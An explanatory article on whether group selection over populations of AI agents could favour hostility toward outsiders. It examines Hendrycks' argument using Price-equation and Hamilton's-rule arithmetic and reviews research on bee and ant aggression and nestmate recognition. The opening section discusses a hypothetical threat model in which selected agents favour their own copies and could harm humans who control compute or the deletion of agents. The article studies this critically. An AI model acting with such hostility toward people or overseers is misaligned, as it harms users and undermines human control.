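# Whether selection over populations of AI agents breeds hostility toward outsiders

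## Selection between groups and the argument about AI agents

Selection changes a population when variants with different heritable traits leave different numbers of copies. It shaped the bodies and behaviour of animals, and some developers use it to produce AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. They try many variants, copy the successful ones with changes and drop the rest. In ants and bees, selection also acts between whole colonies, and these insects coordinate their attacks and tell nestmates from strangers. This raises the question of whether selection over AI agents could favour excluding or harming outsiders, meaning humans or AIs outside an agent's own group.

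In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that competition among companies and armies will act on AI agents much as natural selection acts on animals. Group selection, Hendrycks wrote, "promotes in-group benevolence, but inter-group viciousness". Hendrycks gave the example of chimpanzees, which cooperate within their own troop and attack other troops, and expected AI agents to treat one another as the group and to compete with humans. Whether that follows depends on what selection between groups rewards and which behaviors count as "viciousness".

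### What selection requires

In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three requirements: individuals must differ (variation), some variants must survive and reproduce more than others (unequal copying), and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect (heredity). Any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural transmission. When Lewontin replaced "individual" with "population", the requirements still described a process by which one population increases its share of the species. The requirements do not include scarcity, so two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster.

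Stinging in honey bees shows how colonies can meet the requirements for natural selection. If colonies differ in how readily their workers sting, new colonies resemble the ones they split from, and well-defended colonies survive to split more often, then ready stinging will spread, even though the barbed sting can tear out of the worker's body. Strassmann and Queller (2007), in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*, recount Darwin's argument that stinging meets the requirements of natural selection if it is useful to the community, although it kills some members. Biologists call this colony-level selection because it acts through differences in success between whole colonies. Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, modelled colonies in which only queens reproduce and found that selection there acts wholly between colonies, because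 workers leave no offspring and so cannot outbreed one another.

A developer might run fifty versions of a coding agent with slightly different settings. Every week the developer scores them on a set of tasks, deletes the ten worst and replaces them with altered copies of the ten best. Such a scheme is usually called population-based training. The altered settings supply variation, the copying supplies heredity, and the weekly cull means that some versions are copied more than others. If the developer instead scores teams of agents and copies or deletes whole teams, the scheme becomes the counterpart of colony-level selection. Hendrycks applied the requirements more loosely, to the market as a whole. In that account, a new agent inherits from an old one whenever its makers reuse the old design or data, or whenever it imitates the old one's behaviour, and companies "copy" an agent by adopting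 it.

### The Price equation for two groups

A trait can hurt the individuals that carry it and help their group. To find out which effect wins, biologists use an equation that George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist, derived in London around 1970. For groups of equal size it reads:

mean fitness × change in the trait's mean = Cov(group fitness, group trait) + average within-group Cov(individual fitness, individual trait)

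Fitness is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a group's fitness and trait are the averages over its members. Cov is covariance, which is positive when high values of one quantity go with high values of the other and negative when they go with low values. This form of the equation assumes faithful copying. If offspring differ systematically from their parents, it needs another term to account for the difference.

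Suppose there are ten agents in two groups of five. Without any help, each agent would leave 2 copies of itself. Some agents are helpers. Each helper gives up 1 of its own copies to give 2 extra copies to each of the other four members of its group. Group A has four helpers and group B has one.

| | Helpers | Non-helpers | Group fitness | Share of helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4, leaving 7 copies each | 1, leaving 10 copies | 7.6 | 0.8 |
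| Group B | 1, leaving 1 copy | 4, leaving 4 copies each | 3.4 | 0.2 |

In both groups, each helper leaves 3 fewer copies than each non-helper. Yet 29 of the 55 copies in the next generation come from helpers, so their share rises from 50% to about 52.7%. In the equation, the between-group term is 2.1 × 0.3 = 0.63, because group A is 2.1 copies above the overall mean fitness of 5.5 and 0.3 above the overall share of helpers, and group B is equally far below both. The within-group term is −3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.48 in each group. The two terms sum to 0.15, and dividing by the mean fitness gives the rise of about 2.7 percentage points.

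If one helper now moves from A to B in exchange for a non-helper, A has three helpers and B has two. The costs and benefits are the same and the ten agents still leave 55 copies, but only 21 of these now come from helpers, whose share drops to 38%. Selection between groups depends on differences between them, and the groups are now so alike that the between-group term shrinks to 0.07, while the within-group term grows in magnitude to −0.72.

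Selection between groups can favor a trait even when it does no good. Suppose the helpers are replaced with raiders. Every agent now starts from 6 copies, and each raider gives up 1 of its own to destroy 1 copy belonging to each of the five members of the other group. Group A has four raiders and one peaceful member, while group B has one raider and four peaceful members. A's raiders end with 4 copies each and its peaceful member with 5, while B's raider ends with 1 and its peaceful members with 2 each. Raiding has halved the total from 60 copies to 30, but 17 of the 30 come from raiders, so their share has risen from 50% to nearly 57%. The between-group term (0.36) outweighs the within-group term (−0.16), as it did for the helpers, because the covariance reflects A's advantage over B regardless of how A gained it. Having only two groups makes this result easy to get, because whatever share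 B loses goes to A. Among many groups, damage to one rival would benefit all the others too, including those that gave up no copies to cause it.

### Hamilton's rule and why the two accounts usually agree

Many biologists explain self-sacrificing help without referring to groups. They use Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton published in the 1960s. Under this rule, selection favours helping if rb > c, where c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains and r is their relatedness, or how much more likely than average the two are to share heritable variants.

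The rule holds for the ten agents above. A helper gives up c = 1 and provides b = 8 in total, 2 to each of four groupmates. When A has four helpers and B has one, helpers make up 60% of the average helper's groupmates and 40% of the average non-helper's. The difference, 0.2, is r. So rb is 1.6, which exceeds c, and helping spreads. After the swap, the two percentages are reversed, r becomes −0.2, and helping declines, as the rule predicts. Relatedness can therefore be negative when individuals resemble their partners less than they resemble the population at large.

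*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives both accounts from the same quantity, the covariance between trait and fitness across the whole population, which is why they agree. The first account divides this covariance into a part between groups and a part within them. The second divides it into the effect of an individual's own trait on its fitness (−c) and the effect of its partners' traits (rb). In the example, rb − c is 0.6, and multiplying by the variance of the trait, 0.25, gives 0.15 again.

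Researchers still dispute how far the agreement extends. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) reports a consensus that the classical rule works where effects on fitness are linear and independent, as they are above. Where they are not, for instance where help brings a benefit only if both partners give it, an accurate description needs further terms. An earlier paper, *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (van Veelen, 2020), denied the equivalence outright, which is a minority position. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) reviewed 68 studies on the question and found that 3 reject equivalence, 12 affirm it without reservation and 53 qualify it.

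One of those qualifications that matters a good deal for AI is that a positive between-group term does not prove that anything happened between groups, or even that group members affected each other. Suppose the ten agents never interact, and the fast ones happen to be in the same team. That team will score higher and the equation will give a positive between-group term, even though team membership made no difference to any agent. Martins and Nomura stress that the causal reading depends on the process that generated the numbers. A developer who finds that aggressive teams left more copies has not yet shown that selection between teams favoured aggression.

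Hamilton's rule also applies to agents that have no families. *The inclusive fitness controversy*, a 2017 discussion of the rule's scope, notes that relatedness in the rule's general form can have causes other than kinship. Copying is one such cause. In a mixed population, two exact copies of an agent share every variant, so r is 1 and the rule becomes b > c. Selection then favours any help that adds more to the copy's fitness than it takes from the helper's.

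### Favouritism, exclusion, hostility and spite

Helping one's copies is very different from attacking strangers, and the argument about AI agents is hard to assess if one word covers both. The table separates four kinds of behaviour by their effects, because bees and programs need not have intentions.

| Behaviour | Effect on the actor | Effect on the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| In-group favouritism: helping members of one's own group more than outsiders | Often bears a cost, which the group's gain may outweigh | Misses the help and is otherwise unaffected |
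| Exclusion: refusing outsiders help, access or cooperation, or being unable to cooperate with them | Keeps what it would have shared, or misses a joint gain | Goes without |
| Hostility: acting to make an outsider worse off than if one had done nothing | May gain or lose | Suffers a loss |
| Spite: harming another at a net cost to oneself | Loses on balance | Suffers a loss |

Guard bees at a hive entrance inspect the workers that fly in. *The cuticular hydrocarbon profiles of honey bee workers* describes experiments in which guards accepted day-old bees from their own colony and rejected day-old bees from an unrelated one. Robber bees will empty a colony that cannot resist them, according to *Honey Robbing*, a 2024 review. Turning a stranger away is exclusion. The colony benefits because it keeps its honey, whatever happens to the stranger afterwards. The stranger is worse off than if the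 guard had let it take honey, but no worse off than if it had never come. Guards also bite, drag and sting intruders, as *Testing learning as alternative to the blank slate hypothesis* notes. This is hostility, because a stung bee is worse off than if it had stayed away. The same guard can switch from exclusion to hostility within seconds.

An agent that helps only its own copies, and does nothing to outsiders, shows favouritism. This is still favouritism when the developer has a fixed number of places to fill, so that each copy the agent helps into the next generation pushes something else out. Outsiders then suffer as a result, but the agent takes no action against them and would behave the same way if they did not exist.

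Suppose two teams learned to coordinate separately, each with its own signals for dividing up work. If a member of one team joins the other, the joint task fails. This is also exclusion, although no agent has refused anything, and both sides do worse. Someone who looked only at the falling score could easily mistake the failure for sabotage. Giving the agents a shared code would distinguish the two, because it would fix mismatched signals but wouldn't stop a saboteur from doing damage.

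The hardest case to classify is an agent that gives up some of its own points to lower a rival's score. Suppose an agent with 10 points gives up 2 to take 4 from a rival with 11, leaving the agent ahead 8 to 7. The act is hostile under any scoring rule, but whether it is also spiteful depends on how the developer decides which agents to copy. If the developer copies the agent that ranks first, the act benefits the agent by earning it a copy it would have missed. If the developer instead copies every agent that reaches 9 points, the act is spiteful because the agent gives up its own copy to deny the rival one.

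Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, make the same distinction. They argue that harming others is selfish if the actor later benefits from reduced competition, even if the act seems to disadvantage the actor at the time. Earlier authors had called it spiteful for an animal to hold a larger territory than it needs, but they classify this as selfish because the animal's own offspring benefit from the weakened competition. In their model, spite can evolve only if the harmed individuals are less similar to the actor than the bystanders who benefit.

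The raiders meet that condition. If one of A's raiders stopped raiding, it would leave 5 of 36 copies instead of 4 of 30, a slightly larger share, so raiding reduces its share even after the damage to B is counted. The gain goes to its groupmates, most of whom are raiders too. From inside group A, the same act is parochial altruism, which combines sacrifice for one's own group with hostility toward others. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* observes that confirmed cases of evolved spite are extremely rare in nature, partly because it is difficult to rule out a later benefit to the actor.

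These distinctions expose a gap in one of Hendrycks' arguments. Hendrycks reasoned that AI agents will have far more kinship with one another than with humans, so kin selection would make them nepotistic and biased against us. Under Hamilton's rule, selection does not favour agents that lower their own fitness to help unrelated individuals. But it favours agents that lower their own fitness to harm others only when relatedness is negative, and harm without a net loss of fitness has to benefit the agent in some other way. The argument from kinship therefore supports favouritism and perhaps neglect. Neglect by a powerful agent could still be disastrous for people who depend on it, but it would call for different remedies than hostility.

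### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting hostility from selected agents can now take a definite form.

1. Selection between colonies produced coordinated aggression and the recognition of outsiders in social insects.
2. The cause is a general feature of selection between groups.
3. Some AI training shares that feature.
4. Agents trained in this way will therefore tend toward hostility unless something prevents it.

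Part of the insect premise is well supported. Most insect colonies are families, and many recognise and reject nonrelatives, as Strassmann and Queller describe. ASU News' *Study reveals insect 'supersociety'* also summarises a model by H. Kern Reeve and Bert Hölldobler in which competition between groups produces tightly integrated colonies. But the model concerns unity within the colony, and separate evidence is needed to show that the same competition produced aggression toward other colonies.

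The argument depends more on the second premise, which is too broad as it stands. In the model by Twyman and Gardner, all selection is between colonies, but hostility cannot spread because colonies do not interact and each colony's success depends only on its own characteristics. The helpers and the raiders both spread through a positive between-group term, but only the raiders harmed anyone. If insects and AI agents share a cause of hostility, it must be narrower than selection between groups. The most likely candidate is a situation in which groups can damage each other and a group's share of the next generation rises when its rivals fail.

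So the third premise depends on details of training that the word "selection" doesn't specify. If a developer gives each team its own tasks and copies every team that scores above a fixed standard, the setup resembles Twyman and Gardner's colonies. Letting teams meet in a shared environment and copying the winners is closer to the raiders. Much AI training involves no population, only repeated adjustment of a single network.

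Even if some training does share the feature, going from hostility toward rival agents to hostility toward people is a large step. Selection favoured raiding because A and B were competing for the same places in the next generation. A human who uses or supervises an agent is not competing for those places, so harming that person does not produce more copies of the agent unless the person controls something that limits copying, such as computing power or the decision to delete agents. Otherwise, hostility toward humans would have to arise as a correlated trait, one that changes under selection because it is linked to the trait being selected. For example, an agent that had evolved to harm rival teams might treat anyone without its team's markers as a rival. Finding out whether selected agents generalise in this way requires evidence from the agents themselves, since we cannot derive it from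 the algebra of selection.

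## How selection between colonies shapes aggression in bees and ants

Selection between colonies could have produced the stinging attacks of honeybees only if stinging meets Lewontin's three requirements: colonies must differ in how fiercely they attack, part of the difference must be inherited, and fiercer colonies must leave more descendants. Biologists have good evidence for the first two. The evidence for the third is much weaker, and in the best-documented case the gentler colonies did better.

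### How a honeybee colony attacks

A honeybee hive holds tens of kilograms of honey and thousands of larvae, which attract predators. Guards patrol the entrance. When a guard meets an intruder, it releases an alarm pheromone, a chemical that other bees smell. Workers called soldiers then fly out to sting the intruder, and die doing so. Avalos, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic regions influencing aggressive behavior in honey bees*, describe this as a division of labour, since most workers carry on with other tasks.

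Each bee that stings releases more alarm pheromone, which draws in others, so the attack spreads without any bee directing it. *Consistency and individuality of honeybee stinging behaviour across time and social contexts* (Kannan, Galizia and Nouvian, 2025) reports that the pheromone contains more than 40 compounds, but that one of them, isoamyl acetate, is enough to trigger most of the response. As the concentration rises, a bee becomes more likely to sting up to a certain point and less likely beyond it, which may keep the colony from losing more workers than necessary. Bees are also less likely to sting in a group than alone, so a larger group does not attack in proportion to its size.

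Only workers take part in the attack, and they leave no offspring, so a genetic variant that makes them quicker to sting can spread only by helping the colony reproduce. Avalos and colleagues therefore argue that selection on stinging must act on colonies. In the Price equation, this selection appears only in the between-group term.

The fact that selection acts on colonies doesn't establish whether it favors more or less aggression. Gordon (2015), in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, warns against assuming that a trait raises a colony's reproduction because it looks efficient. In one laboratory colony of leafcutter ants, the smallest and largest workers tested cut leaves more slowly than medium-sized ones, but nobody knew whether slower cutting would leave a colony with fewer offspring. The same question arises for stinging, because a bee that dies defending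 the hive can no longer collect food.

### The colony's genes and the bee's own

Avalos and colleagues looked for a genetic basis for stinging in bees from Puerto Rico, which are gentle on average but vary from hive to hive. They brought colonies of similar size to one field station, hung black suede patches near each entrance and struck the top of the hive 40 times with a piece of cinder block. For two minutes they collected bees as they stung the patches. They then put talcum powder on bees still leaving the hive and later caught the powdered bees that returned with pollen. These foragers had been inside during the disturbance and had gone out to work without attacking. Each colony also received an aggression score, based on the number of stings in the patches and the bees' behaviour at an inspection two weeks later. After exclusions, the team had nine colonies and the genomes of 177 workers.

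Their first analysis compared stinging bees with foragers at about three million places where the DNA varied, and found no significant link between any variant and whether a bee stung. Their second analysis compared how common each variant was in each of the nine colonies with the colonies' aggression scores, and found a significant link for 1,172 variants. The frequencies among foragers tracked a colony's aggression in much the same way as those among the bees that had stung. The team concluded that whether a bee stings depends more on the genes of the whole colony than on its own.

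They also estimated heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that genetic differences account for. It was 0.31 for individual stinging (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.56) and 0.63 for colony aggression (0.50 to 0.75). Stinging is therefore partly inherited at both levels, even though no single genetic variant stood out among individuals. As the team acknowledges, some of the gap between the two estimates may come from measurement. A colony's score reflects the behaviour of many bees, while a single bee's response to one disturbance is a poor guide to its usual temperament.

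Nine colonies are very few for a search through three million variants. If one variant affects aggression, any other whose frequency happens to vary across the nine colonies in the same way will look equally important. Avalos and colleagues think this happened, because most of the 1,172 variants closely tracked the one with the strongest link. Their best candidate is a region of chromosome 7, which also showed signs of recent selection in a separate sample of bees. Their simulations showed that nine colonies can yield very strong statistical results when genes explain nearly all the variation. Still, the type of test they used is only approximate in small samples, where it tends to overstate significance.

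With 177 bees, the individual analysis could easily have missed many variants of small effect, so finding none does not show that a bee's own genes are unimportant. In a commentary on the study, *Honey bee colony aggression and indirect genetic effects*, Sokolowski (2020) also notes that the samples are small and that each colony counts as a single observation. Sokolowski suggests building colonies of bees with an edited version of the chromosome 7 region to see whether their aggression changes.

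Later experiments suggested a larger role for the individual bee. Kannan and colleagues tested 154 lone bees four times each with a rotating dummy. Of those that tried to sting it in the first two trials, 75% tried again in the last two, compared with about 51% expected by chance. Across all their tests, which included pairs of bees, differences between individuals or pairs accounted for five times as much of the variation as differences between colonies. The researchers also put bees of known temperament into groups of six. Gentle bees were no more likely to sting in a half-aggressive group than in an entirely gentle one.

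These findings don't rule out a strong colony influence on aggression, because the bees in the sorted groups had been together for minutes, whereas nestmates live together for weeks. Kannan and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, bees moved into foreign colonies became closer to their hosts in aggressiveness. Either way, colonies differ in aggression, and part of the difference is inherited. Neither study measured whether aggressive colonies left more descendants.

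### How Puerto Rico's bees became gentle

In the 1950s, African honeybees escaped from a breeding project in Brazil and interbred with local bees of European descent. The hybrids, usually called Africanized bees, spread through much of the Americas and became notorious for attacking people. They reached Puerto Rico in 1994. By 2006, about twelve generations later, the island's Africanized bees were roughly as gentle as European ones.

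*Gentle Africanized bees on an oceanic island* (Rivera-Marchand, Oskay and Giray, 2012) documented the change. The study sampled 112 wild colonies, all descended from African bees on the maternal side. On a test of how aggressively bees react when someone opens the hive, Africanized colonies on the island averaged 6.06, compared with 5.05 for Italian bees in the same apiary and 11.75 for Africanized bees in an earlier Mexican study. Bees killed four people in the first four years after the invasion and nobody in the most recent ten. Newspaper reports of attacks fell a hundredfold, though greater public awareness may explain some of that. The bees kept the small wings and resistance to parasitic mites typical of Africanized bees elsewhere.

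Selection is one possible explanation. Another is a founder effect, in which the few bees that reached the island happened to carry an unusually large share of gene variants for gentleness. They may also have interbred with European bees already there. More than one of these explanations could be true, since interbreeding could have supplied the variants that selection then spread.

Avalos, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *A soft selective sweep during rapid evolution of gentle behaviour*, sequenced 30 male honeybees each from Puerto Rico, Mexico and the United States. When a variant spreads quickly, it carries the neighbouring DNA along with it. Honeybees reshuffle their DNA at an extremely high rate, which soon breaks up these stretches, so intact ones point to recent selection. The team found signs of recent selection in many parts of the Puerto Rican bees' genome. In most of these places,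 several versions had become common together and none had taken over completely, which is known as a soft sweep. The Puerto Rican bees grouped with the Mexican ones, and their DNA did not show the pattern the team expected from interbreeding on the island.

The same team found signs that the population had once been very small, and they accepted that the founding colony might by chance have been rich in gentle variants (a founder effect). But all the early reports described the invaders as aggressive, and aggression had persisted in other places that Africanized bees had invaded. The team therefore thought that something must have acted against aggression in Puerto Rico.

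In *Signals of Ancestry-Specific Selection in Gentle Africanized Honey Bees*, Genetti and Corbett-Detig (2025) reanalysed the 30 Puerto Rican genomes with a method that traces each stretch of DNA to European or African ancestors. They estimated that the island bees had about 65% European ancestry, compared with 47% in Africanized bees from the mainland, and thought a recent influx of European DNA on the island could explain their results. In 14 regions, selection appeared to have favoured European ancestry. To test whether chance could produce these signals, they simulated a population that shrank to four bees, then mixed with European bees and evolved without selection. The simulations produced an average of about 0.5 false signals of this kind per genome.

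By then, the case for interbreeding had already grown. In a 2020 study, Avalos and colleagues traced the suspect region of chromosome 7 to European ancestors and thought it had most likely come from bees already on the island. But interbreeding alone is a weak explanation because, as Rivera-Marchand and colleagues observed, diluting the African genes should have affected wing size and mite resistance as well as temper. Selection for gentleness, or for something closely linked to it, fits the evidence better, with European bees as a likely source of some of the genetic variants.

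It is much less clear which variants mattered. The 2017 and 2025 studies used the same island samples, yet their results overlapped in only one region, near a gene involved in serotonin signalling. Genetti and Corbett-Detig also found a signal on chromosome 7, in an area an earlier study had linked to hive defence. But the aggressive mainland bees have almost entirely European ancestry there too, so that area can hardly explain the difference in aggression by itself. They caution that their results are not definitive evidence of selection for European ancestry.

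Researchers have proposed several reasons why gentle colonies might have done better. In 2017, Avalos and colleagues suggested that people had destroyed the most aggressive hives. Puerto Rico is more densely populated than any other part of the Africanized bees' range in the Americas, and its isolation makes it hard for swarms to escape. Genetti and Corbett-Detig add that the government adopted a plan to eliminate aggressive hives soon after the bees arrived. Hive destruction is the best-supported of the proposed causes, but Avalos and colleagues inferred its scale from population density and did not compare destroyed hives with survivors.

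The island also lacks the major predators that attack colonies elsewhere, which would reduce the benefit of stinging. Rivera-Marchand and colleagues add that strong defense may leave colonies short of food, because earlier research found that highly defensive colonies put less effort into foraging, and food can be scarce on islands. Both ideas are plausible, but neither team tested whether predators or food supply changed which colonies survived on Puerto Rico.

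Whatever the cause, selection could turn against aggression without any change in the bees' social system. Workers on the island are as sterile as those on the mainland, and selection on their stinging still acts through the colony. If people destroyed the hives that attacked them, the fierce defence that may once have saved colonies now got them destroyed. So colony-level selection does not inherently increase aggression.

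### Whether aggressive ant colonies leave more offspring

Researchers can measure reproduction more directly in ants, because they can dig up a whole nest and count what the colony has produced. Maák, Trigos-Peral and colleagues (2020), in *Habitat features and colony characteristics influencing ant personality and its fitness consequences*, collected 23 colonies of the ant *Myrmica rubra* from meadows near Kraków. They counted the workers, brood and young queens, then confronted a dozen workers from each colony with a dead worker from another colony. They scored each response from 0 for fleeing to 3 for biting or stinging.

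Colonies with higher average aggression had produced more new queens, but not more offspring overall. The number of new queens is the most relevant measure, since new queens go on to reproduce and workers generally do not. Total production was higher in colonies whose workers differed more from one another in aggression.

Aggressive workers tended to come from productive colonies in meadows with native plants, but not in meadows overrun by goldenrod. Maák and colleagues had expected aggression to matter more in the native meadows, where *Myrmica* nests are denser and colonies compete more with their own species. The result fits the idea that aggression helps colonies when rivals are close, but only 12 colonies came from native meadows, and the analysis counted each colony's output again for every worker tested. Larger colonies were also more aggressive, so success may have made colonies aggressive,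 rather than aggression making them successful.

In *Characterizing the Collective Personality of Ant Societies*, Scharf, Modlmeier and colleagues (2012) tested aggression in 50 laboratory colonies of *Temnothorax nylanderi*, a small ant that nests in cavities in wood. They placed dead ants of the same species from other colonies in the nests. A colony's aggression was not associated with the amount of brood it raised per worker, but colonies that were better at rebuilding a damaged nest entrance did raise more.

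This does not rule out a benefit in the wild. The colonies had lived in the laboratory for about a year and a half, with regular food and no neighbours to fight, and the researchers suggest that behaviour useful outdoors may have mattered less there. Aggression was also hard to measure reliably. A colony's score one week did not significantly predict its score the next, and such noise can hide a weak effect.

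Other evidence is also mixed. Scharf and colleagues cite Wray, Mattila and Seeley, who found a correlation between honeybee colonies' defensive response and their weight. They also cite two studies in which Modlmeier, Foitzik and others found that *Temnothorax* colonies were more productive when their workers varied more in behaviour. All these results are correlations. To show that aggression itself raised reproduction, researchers would have to make some colonies more aggressive and then count their descendants, which nobody did in these studies.

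### Predators and rival colonies

Bees sting largely to defend the nest against predators, which is a serious objection to the bee evidence. Researchers provoke bees by banging on hives or waving dark leather, which resembles a disturbance by a large mammal more than a raid by other bees. The bees of Puerto Rico became gentler toward people, who do not compete with them for nest sites or nectar. Selection could make a colony quick to sting a bear without making it hostile to neighboring colonies. To argue that selection breeds hostility between groups, we need evidence about how colonies of the same species treat each other.

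Honeybee colonies raid one another, and the raids can kill a colony. Zarate, Mukogawa and colleagues (2023), in *Seasonal variation in defense behavior in European and scutellata-hybrid honey bees*, studied European and scutellata-hybrid ("Africanized") bees in San Diego. When they kept both kinds in one apiary, they saw robbing in October and November, and a high proportion of the European colonies were robbed out and died. The researchers mention this to explain why they later used separate sites, and they do not say how many colonies died. Hives in an apiary are also usually closer together than wild nests, which may make raids more common.

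Robbing is hostile, but the robbers gain honey, and they would gain it even if the victims' colony survived and kept competing with them. The raiders in the earlier numerical example, by contrast, could benefit only from the other group's losses. Robbing therefore shows that selection can favour attacks on outsiders who have something worth taking, but not that it favours harming rivals just to weaken them.

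If bees rob mainly to get food, they should rob more when other food is scarce. Zarate and colleagues cite evidence that scarcity increases robbing and makes guards more defensive. In their own study, Africanized colonies were mild in May and became more defensive later in the year, while European colonies changed little on most measures. The two groups lived at different sites, and the researchers fed only the European colonies, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of food.

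Ants regularly fight members of their own species. *Social Structure and Genetic Distance Mediate Nestmate Recognition and Aggressiveness* describes workers as typically defending nest and territory against them, which protects the colony's resources from competitors and robbers. In *The Effect of Social Parasitism by Polyergus breviceps on the Nestmate Recognition*, about 80% of staged meetings between *Formica altipetens* ants from different colonies led to aggression, while the control trials produced none. Free-living ants were more aggressive toward neighbours, which are more likely to compete for the same food, than toward ants from distant colonies, but the difference was only borderline significant.

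*Do host species evolve a specific response to slave-making ants?* reports experiments in which ant colonies from every population tested bit intruding slave-makers more often than they bit strangers of their own species. Slave-makers are parasitic ants that exploit the workers of other species. A fierce response to ants from outside the colony may therefore be due more to parasites than to competition with similar colonies.

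Guards are more hostile to some strangers of their own species than to others. A fertile worker from another bumblebee colony can lay eggs in the nest and leave the residents to raise her young. *Specific recognition of reproductive parasite workers by nest-entrance guards* reports experiments in which bumblebee guards were more aggressive toward fertile foreign workers than toward infertile ones. They directly attacked the fertile intruders in only about 24% of encounters, though, and most of their other hostile responses were threats. Honeybee guards, by contrast, often fight strangers to the death. The researchers suggest that the species differ because losing a guard does little harm to a honeybee colony of many thousands but may hurt a bumblebee colony of a few hundred.

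## How ants recognise outsiders and why some stop fighting them

Ants tell strangers from nestmates mainly by smell. Selection between colonies could favour this ability, since a colony that lets in robbers and parasites loses food and brood. But ants learn much of what counts as an outsider. In a few species, societies whose members don't fight one another now stretch for hundreds of kilometres.

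### From a waxy coating to an attack

Waxy hydrocarbons, molecules made only of carbon and hydrogen, cover an ant's body. Brandt, van Wilgenburg and colleagues (2009), in *The scent of supercolonies*, note that these compounds probably evolved to stop insects drying out and to keep microbes off, and that insects later came to use them for recognition. *Social Structure and Genetic Distance Mediate Nestmate Recognition and Aggressiveness* reports 61 different hydrocarbons in the Mediterranean ant *Pheidole pallidula*.

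An ant's genes largely determine which hydrocarbons it makes, although food and nest material can add others. Nestmates blend their hydrocarbon coatings into a shared colony odour by licking one another, feeding one another mouth to mouth and rubbing together. *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* (van Wilgenburg, Mariotta and Tsutsui, 2022) describes this blending and the steps that follow. The shared odour works as a tag, a marker ants use to sort others into groups.

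A worker that has just emerged from its pupa has almost no odour. Experimenters can move it to another nest, where the residents readily accept it, or raise young workers of different species together. *Neural Mechanisms and Information Processing in Recognition Systems* explains that this stops working after a few days, once the worker has picked up the odour of its nest. Over the same period the worker forms a template, a memory of how its colony smells. From then on it compares the odour of each ant it meets with the template and attacks if the difference is large enough.

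Ants can distinguish nestmates from outsiders very accurately. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that Florida carpenter ants attacked workers from foreign colonies of the same size in all 15 trials and never attacked a nestmate.

Ants do not need to know one another individually to recognise members of their colony. Moffett (2012), in *Supercolonies of billions in an invasive ant*, contrasts them with chimpanzees and elephants, which have to remember everyone in their group. Societies that rely on this kind of memory rarely exceed about 100 members. A society based on a shared odour has no such limit, because ants that have never met can still recognise each other as members.

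### Where to set the threshold

Blending is never perfect, so nestmates differ a little from the template. Some strangers also smell close to it. Suppose a single number measures how far an ant's odour is from the template. Nestmates average 3 and strangers average 6, and both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A guard meets 990 nestmates and 10 strangers. The table gives the average number of mistakes the guard makes at different thresholds.

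| Guard attacks if the difference exceeds | Nestmates attacked (of 990) | Strangers admitted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 157 | 0.2 |
| 4.5 | 66 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 23 | 1.6 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 1 | 5.0 |

Because the two curves overlap, no threshold prevents both kinds of mistake. A more lenient guard attacks fewer nestmates but admits more strangers.

The best threshold depends on how much each mistake harms the colony. If attacking a nestmate does 1 unit of harm and admitting a stranger does 10, total harm is lowest at a threshold of about 5.3, where the guard attacks about 12 nestmates and admits two or three strangers. If admitting a stranger does 100 units of harm, the best threshold falls to about 4.5, where the guard attacks 66 nestmates and keeps out one or two more strangers than before.

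The acceptance threshold model predicts that selection on colonies will favour more hostility when strangers are more common or do more harm. Honeybee guards become more defensive when food is scarce and robbing increases, which fits the prediction, though other explanations would fit too.

Changing the threshold always reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, but ants can sometimes reduce both. In *Pheromone-Induced Accuracy of Nestmate Recognition in Carpenter Ants*, Rossi, Baracchi and colleagues (2018) exposed ants to formic acid, which carpenter ants release as an alarm signal. The ants then rejected more strangers and accepted more nestmates, so alarm does not necessarily make ants worse at telling the two apart. In the example, this would happen if the guard got better at smelling the difference and strangers averaged 7 instead of 6. With a threshold of 5.5, it would then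 attack 6 nestmates and admit 0.7 strangers, both fewer than at the old threshold of 5.

### Giving an ant the wrong smell

Many studies have found that colonies with different odours fight, but these correlations don't show which compounds the ants respond to. Brandt and colleagues tested this in the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, a South American species that people have spread around the world, by synthesising seven hydrocarbons that the ants carry. Five differed in abundance between hostile colonies, and the other two had a similar structure and were easy to make.

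The researchers coated each live worker with a mixture of the synthetic compounds and hydrocarbons from its own colony. They then put the worker in a small dish with ten members of its colony for five minutes and recorded whether any ant flared its jaws, bit or grabbed. Some control workers received only their own colony's hydrocarbons, while others also received one that does not occur on Argentine ants. The experiment included 1,950 trials with ants from five Californian colonies.

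Ants attacked colony mates carrying the synthetic compounds significantly more often than they attacked the controls. The hydrocarbon that Argentine ants lack had no effect, even at five times the usual dose, so an unfamiliar chemical alone was not enough to provoke an attack. A mixture of five synthetic compounds provoked more attacks than a single compound. This fits the idea that aggression increases with distance from the template, but the mixture also contained five times as much synthetic material in total.

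The response to a given compound varied from colony to colony. If the treated ants had smelled like prey, every colony should have reacted in much the same way. Brandt and colleagues took this variation as evidence that each colony relies on its own subset of hydrocarbons. They did not test whether a colony would accept a stranger given that colony's odour.

Air pollution can have a similar effect. In *Oxidizing pollutants can disrupt nestmate recognition in ants*, researchers exposed single harvester ants to ozone, which reacts with hydrocarbons, and then returned them to their nestmates. When the ozone concentration was 100 parts per billion or more, the nestmates butted, bit and threatened the returning ant. The exposed ant hardly ever attacked them, as one would expect if the ozone had changed its odour but not its template.

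### How living with strangers changes the template

If ants learn the template, experience should be able to change it. Bailly, Rossi and colleagues tested this in the clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*, in *Tolerance toward foreigners in ants requires chronic exposure for establishment* (2026). These ants reproduce without mating, so researchers can breed lines of genetically identical workers and choose which genotypes share a nest. Ants from one line normally attack ants from another.

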